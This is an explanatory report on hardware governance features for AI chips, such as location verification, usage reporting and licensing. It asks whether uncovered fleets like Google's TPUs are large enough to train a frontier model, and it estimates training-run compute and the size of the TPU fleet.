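# Non-Nvidia chip fleets and the compute needed for a frontier AI training run

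## What the claim says and how it is measured

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones. Google designs the TPU (tensor processing unit), Amazon designs Trainium, AMD designs Instinct, and the Chinese company Huawei designs Ascend. These five companies' chips account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research institute Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has delivered.

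Because advanced AI depends on large numbers of these chips, some researchers have proposed building governance features into them. A hardware governance feature is a function in the chip, or in its firmware (the low-level software that operates it), that lets an outside party verify or limit how the owner uses the chip. Proposals usually start with Nvidia's chips. The claim at issue is that putting the feature into most of the world's chips does not limit frontier training if another company's chips lack it and there are enough of them to train a frontier model. Google's TPUs are the obvious candidate for such a fleet.

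### Training runs, and what the features would do

Training sets a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The chips process a batch of data, work out how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, apply the changes and repeat with another batch. A large model's weights do not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards and put one on each chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described runs in which hundreds or thousands of chips work together for weeks or months and make thousands or millions of these updates. Frontier runs have since become much larger. No chip can get far without results from the others, so a run needs many chips at once, with fast links between them.

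The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. A frontier training run is a final training run, meaning the one that produces the released model, whose compute is near the largest of its time. The claim doesn't include the compute used for earlier experiments, although a developer who had to work entirely on one uncovered fleet would need capacity for those too.

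Location verification, one of three features that recur in the proposals, establishes roughly where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key that its owner cannot read, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from a chip at most 1,500 km away. Using several servers narrows the region. An owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look further away, and a regulator can then assume the chip is somewhere it isn't allowed. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only version would probably cost under $1,000,000 to set up and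 run for several years.

In usage reporting, which O'Gara and colleagues call compute accounting, a protected part of each chip's circuitry counts clock cycles or some other measure of work, and the chip signs the count. A regulator can add up the signed counts from every chip in a run to see whether the run passed a legal threshold. This works only if the regulator knows which chips took part, since an owner could otherwise leave some out.

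Licensing goes further because it can stop the work. A licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used that up, it shuts down or slows down until the owner obtains another licence. Each licence contains one chip's identity number and a serial number, so the owner cannot copy it to another chip or use it twice. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tougher variant for future chips, in which thousands of small security blocks across the chip each check for authorisation separately. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a related mechanism that caps how many chips can connect to one another at high speed.

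These features are at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility. It rates software location tracking as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no new research. It rates on-chip metering and hardware licensing as plausible but lacking working prototypes, and networking limits built into the chip as speculative. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying a chip's location, verifying its workload and enforcing limits on its use among the field's unsolved problems. So the claim mostly concerns a hypothetical future in which the features work and the remaining question is how many chips have them.

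### The condition

Coverage is the share of the world's AI computing capacity that has a given feature. An uncovered fleet is all the chips of one design that lack that feature.

The share of chips covered is the right measure for some purposes. If customs officers want to find smuggled chips, each additional chip that can prove its location helps a little, so 90% coverage gives them roughly 90% of the benefit. Controlling a particular training run is different, because the run needs a certain number of chips, regardless of what fraction of the world's stock that is. Coverage therefore prevents a run only if every uncovered fleet is smaller than the number of chips the run needs.

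The two measures can differ widely, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose the world has 20 million equally fast AI chips and 18 million of them will not work without a licence, so coverage is 90%. Suppose also that a run the authorities would refuse to license needs 300,000 chips for 100 days.

Suppose also that the 2 million unlicensed chips are all of one design and belong to one company. That company could do the run on 15% of its fleet, or do six such runs at once. To rule the run out, the authorities would have to raise coverage above 98.5%, leaving fewer than 300,000 uncovered chips worldwide.

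If everything else stayed the same, including the 90%, but the 2 million uncovered chips were divided among ten designs that cannot work together, there would be 200,000 of each. No fleet would reach 300,000, and nobody could do the run in 100 days.

Coverage above 98.5% would have ruled out an uncovered frontier run in both worlds, because the leftover chips would have been too few even in a single fleet. Below that level, the answer depends on the size of the largest uncovered fleet, which the coverage figure does not give. The same coverage can also stop being enough as the world's stock grows. If the stock doubles while coverage stays at 90%, each of the ten small fleets grows to 400,000 chips and can host the run. Frontier runs also grow, so the outcome depends on whether they grow faster than the stock.

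Under licensing, a developer could make up a shortfall with covered chips only if the regulator gave permission. Under reporting, the covered chips would reveal the run. Shavit's inspection scheme relies on this. His firmware makes each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and one such record from a forbidden run is enough for an inspector to prove the violation. A developer trying to hide a run would therefore keep covered chips out of it, and the uncovered fleet would have to supply all the compute the run needs.

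The possibility of combining two uncovered fleets is harder to rule out. The second toy world is based on the assumption that chips of different designs cannot share a run. O'Gara and colleagues point out that developers can divide training between separate clusters that exchange only averaged results, and that methods for doing this over slow connections are improving. If those methods work well enough at frontier scale, the condition has to be tested against the total uncovered stock, which makes it much harder to meet.

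### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips follows from four quantities:

N = C / (P × u × T)

N is the number of chips, C is the run's size in FLOP, P is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the average fraction of peak speed that the run achieves), and T is the run's length in seconds. If a run of 10^27 FLOP lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, each chip does 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP. The run therefore needs about 290,000 chips, roughly the number in the toy example.

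Shavit used the same formula without u to work out how many chips an inspector must sample. He assumed that every chip runs at full speed all the time, which gives the smallest number of chips that could do the job. That assumption is cautious for an inspector, but it makes a fleet look more capable than it is, so it should not be used to judge whether a fleet is big enough. For example, Shavit calculated that a hypothetical run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP would take about 412,000 Nvidia H100s a full year. At 40% utilisation, it would take just over a million H100s.

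T is the awkward term because the developer chooses it, while C depends on the run and P on the chip. In the second toy world, the owner of 200,000 chips cannot finish in 100 days, but at the speed and utilisation above, those chips can do 10^27 FLOP in 145 days. Coverage succeeded there only because the example fixed the deadline, and its effect was to shorten the run by 45 days.

Shavit considered whether a developer could evade detection by using fewer chips for longer. Under his scheme this barely helps, because a longer run spans more inspections and each chip is more likely to be selected at some point. That protection applies only to covered chips, whose records inspectors can read. On an uncovered fleet, a developer can extend a run without adding any risk of detection through chip records. Run length is still limited by the other work the chips could be doing, hardware failures,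 and the chance that competitors release something better in the meantime. No formula gives the longest tolerable run, so any claim that a fleet is too small depends on an assumption about run length.

### H100-equivalents

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's peak, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

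The number of bits is how much memory each number in the calculation takes up. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because it believes the major laboratories now train in 8-bit formats and also use them widely to run models. It calls H100e an imperfect proxy based on on-paper specifications, and fleets with equal H100e can train at different speeds for at least four reasons.

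One factor H100e leaves out is memory speed. A chip has to fetch weights and intermediate results before it can multiply them. If its memory delivers numbers more slowly than its arithmetic units can process them, the units sit idle.

The network matters for a similar reason. After each step the chips exchange results, and if the exchange is slow, they all wait. A fleet with excellent links within each group of chips but poor links between groups may be fine for a mid-sized run but bad for the largest. An H100e total doesn't reflect this, because it only adds the groups together.

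Software can matter as much as hardware, though it is less visible on a specification sheet. Getting near a chip's peak performance takes compilers and libraries that engineers have tuned for that chip over years, and a team that has always trained on Nvidia hardware has to rewrite and retune much of its code to switch. Google has trained on TPUs for a long time, so it can get more usable compute from a TPU fleet than a company renting the same fleet for the first time.

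The arithmetic format causes a subtler error. Epoch AI's definition accepts a chip's 8-bit peak whether the chip reaches it with integers or with floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part, but training relies mainly on floating-point. Two fleets can have the same H100e even if one can do 8-bit floating-point and the other reaches its 8-bit peak only with integers. A developer can train in 8-bit on the first but has to use 16-bit on the second, at about half the rated speed. Epoch AI notes that peak speed usually varies inversely with the number of bits, so the choice of format makes no difference in most comparisons. It matters when only one fleet can use the faster format for training.

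The peak speed and the utilisation in the formula must also refer to the same number format. The worked example uses 10^15 FLOP per second, which is the H100's 16-bit speed and the figure Shavit used. The chip's 8-bit speed is about twice that. If the formula multiplies a fleet's size in H100e by the 8-bit peak, utilisation must also be measured against that peak, and it cannot exceed about 50% for a run in 16-bit arithmetic. The example's 40% becomes 20%. Mixing the two conventions overstates or understates the fleet's capability by a factor of about two.

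In practice, u captures all of these differences. A fleet of 300,000 H100e that averages 20% of its 8-bit peak finishes a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 96 days. A fleet of the same size that averages 12%, because its memory is slower or its software less mature, needs about 160 days. A comparison in H100e is therefore enough to show that a fleet can handle a run if the fleet is many times larger than the run requires, but it shows very little if the fleet's size is within a factor of two of the requirement.

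### Four things "constrain" can mean

People who say that a governance feature would or would not constrain frontier training may have different effects in mind. The feature might prevent anyone from completing a run within any period that matters, delay the run, raise its cost, or limit who can do it.

The claim about uncovered fleets is about prevention. If even one such fleet can host the run, nobody can guarantee that the run won't happen. The claim has much less force against the other three.

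In the toy example, an uncovered fleet of 200,000 chips takes 145 days to finish a 100-day run. A developer moving from covered to uncovered chips also loses months adapting its software. If Nvidia's chips carry licences and TPUs do not, some developers will pay to move, and others will accept a chip that suits them less well. Google could presumably also charge more for capacity that nobody else can match. These delays and costs do not stop a determined, well-funded developer, but a regulator might still think them worth having.

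The claim seems weakest on the question of who can do a run. If every Nvidia chip needs a licence and no TPU does, a developer without access to TPUs cannot train at the frontier unless the regulator agrees. The feature then binds everyone except Google and the customers Google accepts. That is a large effect, though possibly an unwelcome one, since it gives the exempt developers an advantage. Whether it is good enough depends on what the regulator fears. A regulator worried about smuggled chips reaching unknown buyers gets most of what it wanted. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), identifies export control as the most promising near-term use. But a regulator who thinks a certain kind of model should not exist at all gets almost nothing, because one exempt developer can build it.

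A fleet that chip features don't cover can still be governed. Google's data centres are hardly secret, and a government can send inspectors to a building whatever chips are inside. Ansari rates physical inspection and the use of cloud providers' billing records as deployable today, and neither depends on a feature in the chip. If the numbers support the claim, it shows that chip features with incomplete coverage cannot achieve prevention on their own.

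### Where the claim comes from

The condition is about as old as the detailed proposals and already appears in Shavit's 2023 paper. He observed that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, that many of these lacked the security hardware his scheme required, that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them, and that developers could also train, less efficiently, on ordinary processors. Together, he wrote, these unmonitored sources set "an implicit lower bound on the minimum training run size" that the scheme could reliably detect. His concern was mainly older chips, whereas the current claim concerns TPUs. Shavit was somewhat reassured that old chips matter less each year as new ones get faster, but this does not apply to a rival product line that its owner keeps renewing.

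Later authors have mostly worried about the same leftover stock. O'Gara and colleagues warned that manufacturers are producing ever more chips without the mechanisms, so the longer the mechanisms take, the larger the pool of chips that are harder to govern. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give the most general version in *How to Catch a GPU*, which classifies enforcement measures for international AI agreements on the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They add that existing chips outside the regime can break the agreement directly if their combined compute exceeds the threshold. Because they count combined compute, they do not assume, as the second toy world did, that separate pools stay separate. They sorted the policies in eight proposals and found more attention to keeping monitored facilities compliant than to catching new chips or finding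 existing ones outside the system. The version about Google's TPUs is a special case of their principle in which nobody needs to find the fleet.

The people who design these features generally include chips other than Nvidia's when they define the scope. Shavit's definition of the relevant chips names Google's TPUs and AMD's MI250 alongside Nvidia's A100 and H100. CNAS wanted a security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that their analysis does not depend on the type of accelerator. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, sets its scope by export classification rather than by manufacturer.

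Nvidia dominates the engineering work. The management programs that O'Gara and colleagues name for monitoring connections in a cluster are Nvidia's, as is the encryption hardware they hope to extend. They acknowledge that data centres use different network layouts and equipment from different suppliers, and that it is unclear whether one approach could work across all of them. Ansari treats the H100 as the most relevant accelerator because its protected computing environment is on the AI chip itself. He considers the AMD equivalent he discusses, which is on AMD's general-purpose processors, less useful for this purpose. Practical work on chip location has also centred on Nvidia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which relays a Reuters report,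 describes an optional Nvidia service for its own chips.

CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary components, and that Google was using on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres. But Google runs that check for its own benefit, on hardware that it designs, owns and operates. An outside party would need a reason to trust the result, and a designer that also owns the chips has the most to gain from secretly exempting some of them.

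Some argue that governments could easily close the gap between Nvidia and the rest if they wanted to. Several companies compete in chip design, but manufacturing is far more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Governments with influence over those companies could in principle require the feature in every AI chip they make, whoever designed it. CNAS made a similar point about the small number of allied countries that would have to agree. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) instead sees the difficulty as getting manufacturers to take part before any mandate exists, and its examples are Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD, but not Google or Amazon.

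Even with a mandate, the uncovered chips would still matter for years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", estimated that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years and that the older chips would remain useful for frontier development for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their design goals include compatibility with different types of accelerator, but they based the second period on Epoch AI's figures for successive generations of Nvidia chips. The estimate also counts from when a manufacturer begins work on the feature, so it doesn't apply to a designer that never does.

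## How much compute the largest training runs use

Developers seldom publish how much compute a training run used (C in the formula above). RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question, notes that the figure for most frontier models is often proprietary. Outsiders have to estimate it from information about the chips, from information about the model and its training data, or from the model's test scores. Each method has its own characteristic error, and the errors are big enough to matter when judging whether a fleet is large enough.

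### Estimates from chips and time

If a developer has disclosed something about its hardware, an estimator can solve the formula for C. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a good example because it also holds the record. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, or about 8.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's 16-bit peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, the run could have used at most 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26, which implies that xAI averaged about 56% of the peak. That is high, and at 40% the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

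Nobody outside xAI knows the true utilisation, and the chip-hours are uncertain too. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3, the previous model, and assumed how much xAI had scaled up the training. It says the company's public statements are often vague.

Epoch AI also estimates that the run used 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million. Both figures are based on the estimated chip-hours, so neither is an independent check on them. The electricity figure multiplies the chip-hours by the H100's 700-watt maximum draw and by allowances for other equipment, cooling and typical load. The cost figure multiplies them by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. If the chip-hours are 50% too high, so are the electricity and the cost. A meter reading from the site would be an independent check.

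Sometimes a training run's compute can only be estimated from its cost. Anthropic has indicated that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that, Epoch AI could only narrow the compute to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

### Estimates from model size and data

The number of weights and the amount of training text are enough to estimate a training run's compute, without any information about the chips. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure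 in Epoch AI's database.

This formula is the most reliable method when both inputs are public. Counting every weight gives too high an estimate for a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that uses only some of its weights for each token. If the model uses one weight in eight, the estimate is eight times too high. The formula covers only the text used in the main part of training. Later stages, in which the model trains on text it generates itself, need a separate estimate.

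For the newest models, the number of active weights and the number of training tokens are both guesses. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the size of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, from the memory of the chips that might run it. The estimate was about 10 trillion weights in total, of which perhaps 0.8 to 1.2 trillion are active for any one token. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many tokens the model was trained on. If the company used about 120 per active weight, a plausible ratio for such a design, the run took between 4.6 × 10^26 and 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. A 50% increase in active weights more than doubles the estimate because a larger model also needs more training data.

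### Estimates from test scores

When a developer discloses neither hardware nor size, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it already knows. It then uses each curve to estimate compute from the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

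Epoch AI measured the error by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that used 1.0 × 10^24. It was much closer for the largest Llama 3 model, giving 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25.

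The benchmark method's error may be large for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025. The method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's analysts later used $200 million as a rough cost for the model's main training stage. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 work out to about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, and at that rate $200 million buys 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the benchmark figure.

Benchmark scores are of little use for estimating the training compute of 2026 models. Training techniques keep improving, so a new model scores higher for the same compute, and the method overestimates how much compute it used. Epoch AI declined to use benchmarks for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excluded "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra computation while answering raises their scores. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

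### The record so far

These are Epoch AI's estimates for some of the best-known models.

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | chips and running time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | model size and data |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | comparison with other models |
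| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | chips, running time, company statements |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | scaling up from Grok 3 |

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 was the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As of mid-2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but its lead over Grok 3 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so their order is uncertain. xAI tops the list partly because it has talked publicly about its hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no training-compute figures for their leading models, so any of them could have completed a larger run that isn't listed.

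### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its main training stage to continue that trend. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the main stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Post-training then makes the model useful. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems many times and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts.

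Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that for most language models, pre-training used to take about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get useful gains from much more reinforcement learning. With these methods, a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training matches what had taken $200 million plus $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

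OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a bigger model, and it needs training tasks that take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released that.

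Epoch AI predicted that this saving would be temporary. One estimate it cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months, and further growth would then raise total compute. The prediction that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 seems to have held up. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the product of its largest training run ever.

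Reinforcement learning also makes FLOP a worse measure of how much hardware a run occupies. While a model is generating its attempts, the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so they do fewer operations per second than in pre-training. A month of reinforcement learning therefore adds less to the FLOP total than a month of pre-training on the same chips. A fleet that looks big enough on a FLOP comparison can take longer than the formula predicts, unless the utilisation figure is an average over both stages.

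Epoch AI points out that a developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. A regulator trying to prevent a capability should probably count it, because the developer cannot produce the small model without the large one.

### The 2026 models

Astra is the only leading 2026 model whose developer has given a chip count. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual name for Nvidia's AI chips). He declined to discuss the model's size or design. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in pre-training and reinforcement learning but gives no compute figure.

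Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the type of chip. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes his figure as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72" and interprets it as about 100,000 server racks. That can't be right, because each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, or about 18 million H100e. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of has 1.5 million H100e. Huang must have meant individual GPUs, which agrees with Brockman.

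Each Grace Blackwell GPU has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them do 10^20 FLOP per second, so a 100-day run would use about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The only dates available are unconfirmed. *GPT 6*, a commentator's page about the model, dates the start of pre-training to around January 2026 and the end to around July. A six-month run would use about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The chip's peak is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, so if OpenAI trained in that format and still reached 40% of peak, the six-month total would be about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

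Even with a fairly solid chip count, estimates of the compute used vary by a factor of more than three and a half. The chip count is also somewhat uncertain, since "more than 100,000" is a minimum and OpenAI may not have used all the chips throughout the run.

One independent analyst used electricity capacity to estimate that the largest 2026 models took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The analyst reasons that each leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and could have given about 300 megawatts of it to a single pre-training run. That much power supports about 200,000 H100s, which would perform roughly that many operations in three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak. The analyst thinks the estimate probably fits Mythos and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

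This estimate is one analyst's inference, and the companies have confirmed none of it. The analyst assumed the share of capacity, the length of the run and the utilisation, and left out reinforcement learning. The analyst also calculates that a run of this size suits a model of about 10 trillion weights, which matches the guess about Mythos above. That match adds little support to either guess, because both rely on similar assumptions about how developers build such models.

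There seems to be no comparably detailed estimate for Anthropic's Fable models, Google's Gemini 4 or xAI's Grok 5. The RAND question is whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and the answer depends on developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates. Based on the arithmetic for Astra, someone may already have done so without leaving enough public evidence to settle the question.

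### How fast runs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the same rate as a doubling every 5.2 months. The trend covers the five largest models at each point in time, whose training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

The effect of coverage depends partly on whether frontier runs grow faster than the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If this growth and the growth of the largest runs both continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest run would double every year, and uncovered fleets with a fixed market share would gradually become too small for it.

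Recent runs may not be keeping to the trend, though. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record for training compute rose about 24-fold, or 3.9-fold a year. If Astra used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the record has since risen only about 2.3-fold a year, no faster than chip sales. The largest runs would then be roughly the same size relative to chip fleets as before. It is unclear from the evidence whether growth has slowed or Astra's compute was at the top of its estimated range.

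A fleet that can't match the largest run could still train a model that many people would call frontier. In its projections of model counts, Epoch AI treats a model as near the frontier if it used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. If the largest run used 1.3 × 10^27, the cut-off is 1.3 × 10^26, well below Grok 3. When those projections came out, the median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

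### Why runs can't get much longer

Training compute has grown partly because runs have become longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If training time stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, growth in compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

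Developers have an economic reason to limit the length of training runs. Chips and training methods improve during a run, but a run that has already started benefits little. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start now with today's technology, or start later with better technology and train for less time. Beyond a certain run length, starting later is the better choice.

A simplified calculation shows where that length comes from. Suppose technology improves at a continuous rate g. A run of length T that finishes on a fixed date then starts with technology e^(−gT) times as good as what will be available at the end. The useful work is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that training methods become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Together, these give about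 a fourfold improvement a year, so g is 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

That is also Epoch AI's published figure, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast methods improve, which could be by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. On the current trend, frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On the same trend, frontier runs in late 2026 would last about seven months, so the unconfirmed six months for Astra's pre-training is at least reasonable.

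The limit is soft, however. In the same simple model, a run twice as long as the optimum still does 74% as much useful work by the finishing date. A commercial developer would rather not lose the other 26%, but a government, or a company that has no other chips to use, might accept it. That company would also have less reason to wait before starting. If its fleet isn't going to improve, waiting brings only better methods, and the best length rises to about 11 months. So nine months is a sensible ceiling for a competitive commercial run, but a developer limited by coverage to a single uncovered fleet could train for somewhat over a year.

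### A range for late 2026

A low figure for a frontier training run in late 2026 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. That figure would be right for late 2026 only if no run had used more compute than the mid-2025 record.

The central estimate is 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which assumes that the number of chips OpenAI and Nvidia have given for Astra ran for five months at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Five months is an assumption between a conventional 100-day run and the length implied by the dates on *GPT 6*. The independent analyst's electricity-based estimate is the same, but both calculations assume the 40%, so they could easily be wrong in the same way.

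A high estimate for the largest training runs is 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is Grok 4's training compute scaled up by 17 months of growth at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year. Epoch AI's interval for that rate, fourfold to sixfold, gives 3.6 to 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Astra's 100,000 GPUs would need more than nine months to do 5 × 10^27 FLOP, even in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak. PC Gamer reports that 400,000 GPUs are due to come online for Astra's successor, and on the same assumptions they could do it in about 72 days.

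## How large the TPU, Trainium and Instinct fleets are

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has. AMD reports its AI chip revenue only as part of a larger total, and Amazon has given only one figure, for one generation of Trainium. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate the missing figures, using a different method for each company.

### TPUs

Broadcom prepares Google's TPU designs for manufacturing, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom reports its AI revenue every quarter, so Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue came from Google and divides it by the price of a chip to get the number of TPUs sold.

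In its 2025 fiscal year, which ended on 2 November 2025, Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI semiconductors, including networking chips. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up about 65% of that, or $13 billion. Broadcom doesn't disclose Google's share of the accelerator revenue, but outside estimates put it at about 90%, which makes Google's spending roughly $11.7 billion.

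Google's capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025, which allows a loose check. TPU spending was between $7 and $7.5 billion in 2024, so if it grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12 to $13 billion in 2025. Other analysts estimate $11 to $13 billion. The 2024 figure is fairly solid, because Broadcom had only two main customers for custom accelerators that year, Google and Meta, and Meta reported spending about $987 million.

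Nobody outside the two companies knows what Google pays per chip, so Epoch AI builds up a price from the cost of the parts. It adds the processor, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's packaging (which joins processor and memory in one unit) and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. For the v6e, a sixth-generation TPU, the total is $1,600 to $1,900. Then it allows for Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps a fraction m of the price as gross margin, then

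price = cost / (1 − m)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,700 to make sells for $4,250. Epoch AI's median price estimate for the v6e, which accounts for the full range of costs and margins, is $4,100.

Epoch AI considers a margin of 50% to 65% plausible for Broadcom. A chip that costs $1,700 to make would sell for $3,400 at the bottom of that range and about $4,860 at the top, so the same spending buys 43% more chips at the lower margin. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn about the same margin as the whole company, which was then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said the margin was lower than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that it had fallen to between 45% and 50%.

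TPU versions differ in price and speed, so Epoch AI also estimates how many of each Broadcom made. After talking to experts, it assumes two parallel product lines, each switching quickly from one version to the next. The cheaper line, mainly for running models, went from the v5e to the v6e. The line for training, whose chips have more memory, went from the v5p to the v7. The v6e dominated fiscal 2025, and the average price across all versions works out to about $4,300. Dividing $11.7 billion by $4,300 gives about 2.7 million chips.

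The last step is to convert the chips to H100 equivalents (H100e). A TPU v5e counts as 0.20 H100e, a v5p as 0.46, a v6e as 0.93 and a v7 as 2.33. With the 2025 mix of versions, the 2.7 million chips equal about 2.3 million H100e.

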